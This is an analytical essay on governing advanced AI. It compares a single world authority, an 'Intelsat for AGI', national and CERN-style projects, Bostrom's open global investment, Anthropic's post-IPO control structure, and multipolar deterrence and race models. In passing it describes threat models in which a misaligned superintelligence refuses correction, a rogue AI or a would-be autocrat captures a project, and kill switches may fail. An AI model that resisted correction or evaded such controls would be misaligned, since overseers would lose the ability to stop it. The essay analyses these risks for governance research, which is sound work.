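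Forethought's second feature is that several governments should share control, so that if one turns authoritarian the others can resist. A simple model in Forethought's footnotes assumes that a democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of being someone who would try to make the project an autocracy. If n countries would have to cooperate to do it, the chance that all their leaders are like this is 0.2ⁿ, which is 20 percent for one country and 0.16 percent for four.

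Third, the members should be democracies rather than all countries, because the United States would have to give up so much power in a global democracy that it might prefer to act alone. Forethought adds two more controversial reasons, one about numbers and one about public opinion.

The argument from numbers compares how many people each arrangement represents, in orders of magnitude. Going from a single ruler to a hundred million represented people gains eight, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion gains only one. Most beings with moral status are animals, digital minds or not yet born, and would have no vote either way. The strength of this argument depends on what votes are for. Forethought wants a diversity of moral views among the deciders, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and have to compromise with the rest. The hundredth million voters probably do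 add less diversity than the first million. But if people need votes to protect their own interests, the absolute number of people is the right measure. The eight likely members (the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia) have about 750 million people, so a coalition of them would leave more than seven billion, nearly ten times as many, without a vote.

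The argument from public opinion is that a global electorate might vote for authoritarian rule. Forethought reports that 64 percent of respondents in a survey of 24 countries approved of government by a strong leader or the armed forces, against 31 percent in the likely member countries. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which contains the survey data, gives 31 percent as the median across all 24 countries, with results from 8 percent in Sweden to 85 percent in India. The 64 percent probably comes from weighting countries by population, since India has about two fifths of the 24 countries' combined population.

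Weighting by population is reasonable for estimating how a world electorate would vote. But the respondents were judging a strong leader for their own country, and an Indian voter who wants one in Delhi may not want a foreign ruler. Support may also be shallow. When Pew Research Center asked an open question about how to improve democracy, no more than 1 percent in any country suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system. Still, 31 percent is not a reassuring figure for countries that are supposed to be safe.

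Fourth, the first arrangement should be temporary, and its founders should bind themselves to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. Designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

Fifth, each country's voting power should be fixed and weighted. If votes followed population, a country could take over by creating many digital citizens or having robots raise many children. If every country had one vote, a state of three million people would have over a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that weights matching populations at the start could become very disproportionate if nobody may change them.

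Sixth, countries outside the project should receive major benefits and credible reassurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. A country that expects to lose its independence might steal the model, skimp on safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

### What earlier international bodies suggest

No single authority has governed the whole world, but states have built many smaller central authorities. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws lessons from them about whether one global institution should oversee AI.

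The first advantage of a single authority is political power. The World Trade Organization has such standing that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. No body has comparable authority over the environment, and efforts to solve one environmental problem can worsen another. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments encouraged hydrofluorocarbons as a replacement for ozone-destroying gases, although these are potent greenhouse gases themselves. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. The second advantage is efficiency. With one institution, states don't pay for several secretariats that do the same work, and poorer countries and campaign groups don't have to send people to meetings all over the world.

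However, central institutions are slow to set up. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs, while the round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut. Cihon and colleagues note that talks on new technologies are hardest when a few states have far more at stake than the rest and when expertise is uneven, and both are true of AI.

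Central institutions are also brittle, so they may fail when circumstances change. Lobbyists need to capture only one body, although the powerful also have an advantage in a scattered system, since only they can afford to take part in every forum. An institution that does not work may also survive and block better attempts. Strict rules deter potential members, while wide membership tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators diluted the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left for a time.

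Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could do better than scattered ones, but that locking in a bad one would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They suggest periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which end an arrangement on a set date unless its members renew it.

These lessons apply unevenly to a singleton. A world authority with superintelligent staff might decide very quickly, so the evidence on slowness is mainly relevant to the negotiations to found it. The evidence on brittleness probably understates the problem. Countries could leave or ignore the Kyoto Protocol, which limited the damage a poor design could do, but nobody could leave a singleton.

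### Capture by an autocrat

A single world authority would give an aspiring dictator more power than anything else they could seize. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, an earlier Forethought analysis, tentatively concluded that merging Western projects would probably do net harm because it would concentrate power, though the researchers were very uncertain.

The main reply is shared control, and its strength depends on the 0.2ⁿ model, which assumes that democratic leaders turn authoritarian independently of one another. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic, and they hold the largest share of the world's population on record. They include Britain and the United States, which lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. So two of Forethought's eight likely members are moving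 the same way at once.

Even modest correlation changes the result. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an authoritarian wave in which each leader has a 60 percent chance of turning, and that each has a 10 percent chance otherwise. Each leader's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance that four turn together is 0.2 × 0.6⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴, or about 2.6 percent, which is 16 times the model's figure. Shared control still helps, because 2.6 percent is far below the 20 percent chance that a single leader turns.

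Sharing control of a world authority among several countries is a safeguard only if no single country can decide alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the United States 52 percent of the votes, because Washington would probably refuse a smaller share. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what to align the AI to and whether to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founding countries, so on paper no country could make those alone.

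A leader planning a coup would ignore the voting rules, however, and half the data centres would be in the United States. The same proposal therefore gives all founding members access to kill switches for the data centres, and divides the encrypted model among them so that nobody can run it unless two thirds of them consent. If these safeguards worked, they would protect against capture better than any voting rule, but nobody knows whether they would hold up against a superintelligence whose operator wanted to get round them.

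Fixed voting weights do address the narrower danger Forethought introduced them for, a race to breed or copy voters, but they create lasting unfairness. Druschke and Nievas (2026) find that in the International Monetary Fund, whose members acquire votes at a fixed price, voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to the size of their economies, and high-income countries hold 70 percent of the votes.

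### A single point of failure, with nobody outside

Bostrom points out that states can turn bad too, but when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. A badly run state normally faces pressure from outside. Competitors overtake it, neighbours may intervene, people emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and more successful societies give reformers something to copy. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. Outside correction would be absent from the first day, however long the regime lasted.

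A coalition of democracies doesn't remove the problem. Ebenezer Dukakis, commenting on the EA Forum version of MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), expects that voters everywhere would start treating national elections as contests for control of the world authority. Parties with similar views would then form one worldwide electorate, and a failure in one member country would probably come with failures in others. Another commenter noted that no elected government has faced a situation where officeholders could seize so much power so fast.

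Bostrom replies that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. This would guard against honest mistakes, because better results in one region could reveal a worse policy in another, but not against a bad ruler, who could abolish the variety.

The other reply is that the founding terms would be temporary. The United Nations is a useful test of this, because several details of its Charter were accidents of 1945. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, says France got a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence, and that France had to be persuaded to accept. France still has the seat and the veto, so those terms have not been temporary.

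To compensate states that disliked the veto, the drafters of the UN Charter promised a conference within ten years to review the Charter, as Ponzio (2026) describes in *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*. In 1955 the General Assembly and the Security Council agreed to hold it at "an appropriate time". A committee on arrangements repeatedly found that the time hadn't come, then stopped meeting in the late 1960s, and the conference has never taken place. Any change it recommended would in any case have needed ratification by all five permanent members.

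The Charter stayed in force whether or not anyone reviewed it, so it is evidence against promises to talk later more than against sunset clauses. If an AGI project lost its legal authority on a fixed date, those with the most power would have a reason to negotiate. But the deadline could still come too late. Forethought's draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. In the scenario that motivates the design, the project could gain a decisive advantage well within five years, and whoever controlled it would then decide whether to honour the deadline. Interim terms are therefore a good remedy for an honest mistake in the founding rules but a poor one for a seizure of power.

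### Promises to those left out

Of the 2026 proposal's assurances to outsiders, only the commitment that the project won't use AI against their sovereignty has the same weakness. Countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, and a share in a 10 percent stake reserved for such countries. They could check the access, trade and payments year by year, and resume their own AI programmes if these stopped. While they could still do that, the offer might well dissuade them from theft or attack.

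The promise about sovereignty is different because it matters only once the project is strong enough to break it. By then, no outside power could punish a breach, and the Chinese and Russian governments would know this before they signed. They might still sign if they had some physical control over the project, such as their own kill switches, but the proposal gives those only to founding members.

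## Who should run the leading AI project

If the first AGI project might end up governing the world, the rules about who owns it and who votes in it matter far more than usual. Most proposals copy an older body: the Manhattan Project, in which the American government built the atomic bomb; CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva; or Intelsat, a treaty organisation that ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that companies build AGI and that people all over the world be able to buy shares in them, which is closer to the present arrangement.

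### A national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests the Defense Production Act as a legal route. The Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence.

In a national AGI project, only the government would make decisions, so American voters would at best control it from a distance. They had almost no control over the Manhattan Project. A handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman found out only after Roosevelt's death. The profits from a national AGI project would go to the American treasury, and the 95.8 percent of humanity outside the United States would have no vote and no shares in the project.

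Allies who help build a technology can still lose access to it. Britain and, to a lesser extent, Canada took part in the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war unless both sides ended it. But Congress cut the allies off with the McMahon Act in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Rival states would gain nothing from an American success, so an American national project gives them the most reason to race, steal or sabotage.

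### A scientific consortium

CERN's member states share the cost of equipment that few of them could afford alone. Each has one vote on the governing council, and the laboratory publishes its results rather than selling them. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) lists 22 members and a 2018 budget of about 1.15 billion Swiss francs. Associates and observers, which then included the United States, Russia and Japan, could take part without a vote.

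*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several versions of a "CERN for AI". One would train the most advanced models, and another would only study how to understand and control AI systems. Only the first could be the leading project, and it would need far more money than CERN. Anthropic alone has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is several hundred times CERN's 2018 budget.

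Bostrom thinks the great powers might accept a consortium more readily than an American project. But a state could join and keep its national programme as well, and its scientists could carry the consortium's secrets home, which isn't a problem for joint physics projects because they have little to hide. A consortium would probably lead only if its members also banned every other project, and if they were willing to do that, they might accept the same ban under another governance model.

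### Intelsat

Intelsat was a business as well as a treaty body. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its early history. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to set up a satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites, and in return they got the service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical data. Their firms also got supply contracts, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

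Each country's share of the votes was based on its estimated use, which gave the United States just over 60 percent. New members could take at most 17 percent in total, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. But on fourteen important kinds of decision, the United States needed another 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so it needed at least one European vote. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, fell to 8.5 percent. Those three countries could then supply the votes, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

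The interim agreements required the American government to call talks on permanent agreements. The talks began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, and let members set up regional systems. The Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small. Intelsat lost market share to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

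Forethought infers from the history of Intelsat, the international satellite communications consortium, that states can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value, and that the leading state may gain from sharing control even when it could act alone. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on other countries would have undermined it. Forethought also concludes that weighted votes with supermajorities can satisfy both a dominant state and its allies, and that a small group can move quickly if it leaves the hardest questions for later. Intelsat's founders reached interim agreements only two years after the American satellite law passed, partly because the United States kept the UN out of the talks.

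The renegotiation is the part least likely to carry over to AGI. The American negotiators expected their technical lead to shrink, so they accepted less influence later in exchange for control at the start. A lead in AI might grow, because AI systems can speed up AI research. A country whose lead is growing has little reason to accept a smaller vote. But the United States depends on its allies more than it did in the 1960s, above all for Taiwanese chip factories and the Dutch machines that equip them, which gives the allies more bargaining power.

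Forethought's detailed 2026 draft of an "Intelsat for AGI" would divide the project's equity in the same proportions as its votes. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries that agree not to train advanced models would share 10 percent, half divided equally by country and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be for sale to companies, individuals and other states, though only states could vote. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade with the project.

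Allies could push the US into such a deal by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment or to bar their citizens from American AI projects. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter copy of the proposal, adds in a footnote that its author has become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now gives more weight to the chance that the intelligence explosion will be milder and to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

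### Open global investment

Under Bostrom's model, investors own the AGI developer and governments regulate it. In his main example, an American company lists on the stock exchange, and private individuals, pension funds and foreign governments buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country. The US government could still block unsafe products or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

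Shareholders vote, but not necessarily in proportion to what they own. Bostrom imagines ordinary shares with one vote, a second class with 10 votes and a third with 1,000, some of which might go to founders. The company could reserve the stronger classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The numbers are only illustrations, but choices like these could greatly change who controls the company. If 1 percent of all shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 percent would cast 91 percent of the votes. Poor people would be left out even though no rule excludes them, because they have no money to invest.

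Owning a stake in the company is supposed to give rival governments a reason not to sabotage the project. A government that owns 20 percent loses a fifth of the company's value if it wrecks the data centres. But if it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington would freeze its shares in a crisis, which is when it would be most tempted to attack, its expected loss is only a tenth. Bostrom suggests spreading data centres over several countries and giving a group of states kill switches that work only if enough of them agree.

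He also argues that property is safer than a treaty. Under American law, a later act of Congress can override a treaty, while the Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation when the government takes property, and foreigners can sue for it. He also gives exceptions, none of which involved an asset that might decide who rules the world. In 1935 the Supreme Court let the government cancel clauses that promised payment in gold, and emergency laws have allowed it to freeze foreign assets.

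The model could involve one company or many, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. With one company, the government could hold back competitors or let the company buy them, which would give the company time to pause and test a dangerous system. With many, competition lowers prices and keeps any single board from having too much power, but a company that declines to sell something harmful may lose the sale to a competitor.

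### Objections to open global investment

Some critics object that the model will not work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper pointed out that China has weaker property rights and more party interference, so investors in a Chinese AGI company would have little protection. Bostrom answered that this makes the Chinese version less likely, not less desirable. That is fair, but feasibility is the model's main advantage, so the case for it weakens if it becomes much less feasible. He accepts that rivals would probably keep their own projects, since Washington might still refuse to sell them the best systems. He claims only that a stake would make them somewhat less desperate than a Manhattan Project would.

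Other critics think the model will not do enough. One said that it describes the status quo and does not address a company using AGI to seize power, or an AGI seizing power by itself. Bostrom replied that every governance model has to deal with rogue AI, and that his has two vetoes, because both the company and the government must approve a risky step, while a national project has only one. But he also thinks that fast progress may require government officials inside the company and constant consultation, and the closer the two become, the less protection the second veto gives. He agrees that this is the wrong model for people who want to stop AGI altogether.

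The last complaint came from the computer engineer Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. He objected that the model would legitimise enormous windfalls for founders and early investors who, in his view, had made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against retroactively confiscating what people earned under the existing rules. Governments could still add higher tax brackets, such as an extra 10 percent on gains above $1 trillion. That would be compatible with a promise not to confiscate, but it would barely reduce the windfall.

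Another commenter worried that insiders would steer a superintelligence to benefit themselves over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities also abuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse.

Several of Bostrom's replies rely on the model being only for the transition to full superintelligence, after which people would redesign governance with superintelligent advice. This excuses a good deal of imperfection, but the voting rules still matter because whoever holds power at the end of the transition would have the most influence over the redesign, and Bostrom himself expects the model to shape the conditions for what comes next.

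### How close present practice comes

Anthropic was private when Bostrom wrote in mid-2025. It filed to go public in October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the listing raised a record $81.3 billion and that up to a fifth of the shares on offer were for small investors. Practice has therefore moved towards Bostrom's model on access to investment.

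Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. A company of the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else, including the other three seats. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can outvote all the public shareholders together on those matters. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but strategic partners like them hold shares without general voting rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

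The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, though the directors it elects could. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If fewer than three founders remain in the company for 90 days in a row, the founders' share lapses after a further transition of 450 days, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

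A foreign fund can share in Anthropic's profits but can't buy a say in what the company builds. This limit protects the company's mission from investors who care only about profit, which some critics of corporate AGI would welcome. But it also removes one of the things Bostrom wanted to offer rival states.

### Who gets the gains

| Model | Shareholders | Host or member states | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
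| National project | Nothing, apart from contractors' profits | All profits, for one state | What that state sells or gives away |
| CERN | Nothing | Knowledge and access | Whatever is safe to publish |
| Intelsat for AGI | Up to 23 percent | 67 percent, for nine founders | 10 percent, and restricted access |
| Open investment, one company | Monopoly profits after tax | Tax, mainly for the host | Public spending and gifts |
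| Open investment, many companies | Smaller profits after tax | Less tax on profits | Lower prices |

Bostrom compares a national project with open global investment using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people own the whole project in equal parts, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2 percent of humanity, so a US project owned equally by all Americans scores about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and concludes that open investment is more equal.

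The same method gives the Intelsat draft a figure of about 0.9 at worst. This assumes each state's equity belongs equally to its citizens, every country qualifies for a share of the 10 percent, and a handful of people buy the entire 23 percent on sale. The draft would therefore be clearly more equal than a national project, and about as equal as open investment or slightly more so. An American would still have more than two hundred times the stake of an Indian, whose country would get no more than Tuvalu from the half shared equally by country. However, the founders would have to pay for their equity, and citizens may never receive what their governments earn.

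Under open investment, the host country also gains from taxes. Suppose the company makes $100 of profit, the United States taxes it at 21 percent, and Americans own 60 percent of the shares. The United States then receives 21 + 0.6 × 79, or about $68, compared with $52 under the Intelsat draft. Other governments would have good reason to prefer the treaty.

Bostrom thinks very large gains might make these differences unimportant. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 percent, every person alive could have about ten solar systems. Today, even giving away a much larger share provides far less per person. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. At the offer price, their shares were worth about $141 billion, so the pledge comes to roughly $14 for each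 person on Earth.

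## Several powers that hold each other in check

In a multipolar world, the powers could correct each other's mistakes, whether they are states, companies or AI systems, while a single world authority would have no outsiders to correct it.

### The case for several powers

The developers of a single ruling AI would have to align it correctly on the first attempt, because a superintelligence with unintended goals and no rivals could refuse correction. People seldom get difficult things right the first time. Researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors, since hardly anyone expected AI to take that form. Developers found methods that work reasonably well by releasing one language model after another and seeing what went wrong. Several powers of similar strength could keep learning from mistakes in this way, because a better system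 from somebody else would soon overtake a faulty one.

If one power's AI goes rogue, the others might also be able to stop it. Every society has violent criminals, but they don't run it, because most people cooperate against them. Suppose five developers each have an independent 60 percent chance of aligning their AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99 percent, and the chance that at least one fails is 92 percent, so the world will very likely have both aligned and misaligned systems. The aligned systems can probably stop the misaligned ones, unless a single system can do irreparable damage before the others react.

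Coming second in a race would also matter less. A company a few months behind would lose customers, and a state would lose some influence, but neither would be at the winner's mercy. A would-be dictator who captured one government would still face all the others. Suppose four powers have strengths of 35, 25, 20 and 20. The strongest could defeat any one of the others, but any two of them together could defeat it.

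All of this presumes that no project pulls decisively ahead and that the balance is reasonably peaceful. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats stability among competing powers as a precondition for people to benefit from AI while keeping real influence over their lives. There are several proposals for achieving that stability, and some of them conflict.

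### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. If the rival kept control of the system, it could dictate terms to everyone, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and because every state would expect this, none would try to build such an AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

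The sabotage would escalate in steps. Spies would watch a rival's progress. If the rival seemed to be making a bid for dominance, they might secretly corrupt its training runs, then attack its computers or its supply of chips. Missile strikes on data centres and power stations would be the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on the steps in advance, allow inspections, and build jointly controlled off-switches, so they could stop a dangerous project without violence. The great powers could then improve their AI at a similar, regulated pace.

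*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may be the default. It cites the Allies' sabotage of Nazi Germany's weapons programme, US and Israeli sabotage of Iran's, and US sabotage of North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage programmes they fear. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and the other two targets were much weaker than the United States. None of these cases involved one nuclear superpower attacking the most valuable industry of another.

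IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by an American think tank, separates the prediction that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) will happen from the recommendation to bring it about. The prediction requires that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, that China would respond with sabotage, and that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be 34 percent.

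Critics mostly dispute the later links in the argument. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. There is also no obvious threshold at which to strike. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, doubts in *Refining MAIM* that states could agree on red lines they can monitor, or that sabotage would stop progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to tell how far a rival has got. A state that can't tell may strike too early, out of fear, or too late.

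Mazarr also thinks the comparison with MAD is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, peace depends on each side staying able and ready to attack first. In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that sabotaging a rival's bid for total power is self-defence against aggression, and that norms will change once states understand the stakes, as they did with nuclear weapons. That may answer the charge that sabotage is illegitimate, but it doesn't help a state that can't tell whether a rival is seeking total power.

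### A switch for every state

In a multi-sovereign version of MAIM, an international body would gather most of the world's advanced computing power into a few secure sites so that member states could see how it was being used. The body could cut off any project that crossed an agreed limit. Each member state could also intervene on its own, first with a shutdown switch and in the extreme case by force, which is meant to keep the body from becoming tyrannical.

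Requiring more states to agree before using a switch makes unjustified halts less likely, but it also makes justified ones harder. Suppose ten states each have a 5 percent chance in any year of wanting to halt development for a bad reason, such as extortion. If their motives are independent, the chance of an unjustified halt is about 40 percent a year when any one state can use the switch and about 1 percent when three must agree. But then two states that spot a real danger can't halt development on their own.

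Powers could still cheat. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a biological weapons programme with some 40,000 staff. Western intelligence badly underestimated its size until defectors described it. An AI programme may be easier to hide, because better algorithms and techniques increase what a fixed stock of chips can do by perhaps ten times a year. At that rate, a secret data centre with a hundredth of the official chips could match today's official system in two years. Preventing this would require inspectors almost everywhere, and the body that employed them would start to resemble the single authority it was designed to avoid.

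### Technology that favours the defender

Another way to keep the balance is to make attacks fail, which sometimes works very well in software. seL4, the small core of an operating system, gives each component access only to the memory it needs, so an intruder who breaks into one component can't reach the others. Its developers proved mathematically that this isolation holds. In a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, autonomous vehicles built on seL4 withstood professional hackers. AI could make such proofs easier to produce and find flaws before attackers do, though attackers can also use AI to search for flaws.

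Biology is harder to defend than software, because nobody can redesign the human body to be secure. If a single user could start a deadly pandemic, the number of users would matter more than the balance between them. With a one in 10,000 chance per user per year, the annual risk would be about 0.1 percent for ten users and 63 percent for 10,000. A world where several powers each keep tight control over dangerous AI is therefore much safer than one where everybody has it, even though both are multipolar.

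Defensive technology also weakens deterrence by sabotage, which requires data centres to stay vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert interference, only missile threats would be left. The situation would then be dangerously unstable, because states would have to go to war without trying milder steps first.

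*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons, whichever country is ahead in AI. Mazarr similarly proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, keep up with each other, and prepare their societies for accidents and attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, with no single moment that gives one side control. If he is wrong, even a resilient country might face a rival that has overtaken it completely.

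His plan also has conflicting aims. He wants each side to know as much as possible about the other's AI, but also to hide and disperse its own data centres, which would keep the other side from learning about its AI. And when everyone is sure that one side is about to gain overwhelming power, the other side would most want to believe its promise of restraint, but the promise would be hardest to believe then.

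### Bargaining with AI help

Even hostile powers usually have a deal available that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two of them dispute something worth 100, and in a war, each would have an even chance of winning it and would suffer losses worth 10. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both do better with any division that gives each more than 40. They may still fight because they misjudge the odds, can't find a deal, or don't trust each other to keep it.

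AI could reduce these obstacles. An AI agent working for a state or a private person could search for compatible interests around the clock, compare thousands of possible deals and draft the terms in minutes. Abundance would also help. If AI made the disputed prize ten times as large and war still destroyed the same share of it, fighting would destroy ten times as much, and powers that already had plenty would have less use for a bigger share.

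Programs might also make promises that people can't, because two programs could read each other's code and each cooperate only after checking that the other will. A program that would betray its partner would be found out before the deal and gain nothing. However, today's AI models are enormous tables of numbers, and nobody can prove from those numbers how a model will behave. A state could also show the other side one program and run another.

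Bargaining works worst when power is shifting. Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. One side's chance of winning will rise from 50 percent to 80 percent next year. It could then get 70 by fighting, so it would concede at most 30. The other side can get 40 by fighting now. Unless the rising side can commit to conceding more later, the declining side does better by attacking now, however skilled its negotiators are. AI makes such sudden shifts more likely. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* adds that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously with the parties' power, and that failures could include threats meant to cause suffering.

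### Why rivals might cut safety

The main objection to a multipolar world is that competitors skimp on safety to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster equally bad for everyone.

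A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more capability matters relative to corner-cutting.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. Lowering safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, at s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

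The formulas for the other cases, in which teams know their own capability or everyone's, give these risks when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity raises the risk in this model. So does more information, because a leader who can see a rival close behind will take risks to stay ahead. More teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

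The model assumes that the first AI settles everything, so it describes a race for sole rule better than a lasting rivalry between several powers. If losing isn't fatal, enmity in the model's sense is low. With five teams and an enmity of 0.1, the risk is 0, 3 or 12 percent, depending on what the teams know. But if the teams' leaders believe the winner will rule the world, they may gamble as though that were true, even if no team could actually do so.

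### When rivals would cooperate

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) looked for conditions under which two countries would slow down. In their model, each country chooses a careful pace or a fast, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes fast, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either goes fast, both lose c because of the added danger.

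Going fast while the other country is careful brings an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected prizes. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, so the extra is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The expected payoffs to one country are then:

| Choices | c = 8 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 70 | 70 |
| It goes fast alone | 74 | 62 |
| It is careful while the rival goes fast | 50 | 38 |
| Both go fast | 62 | 50 |

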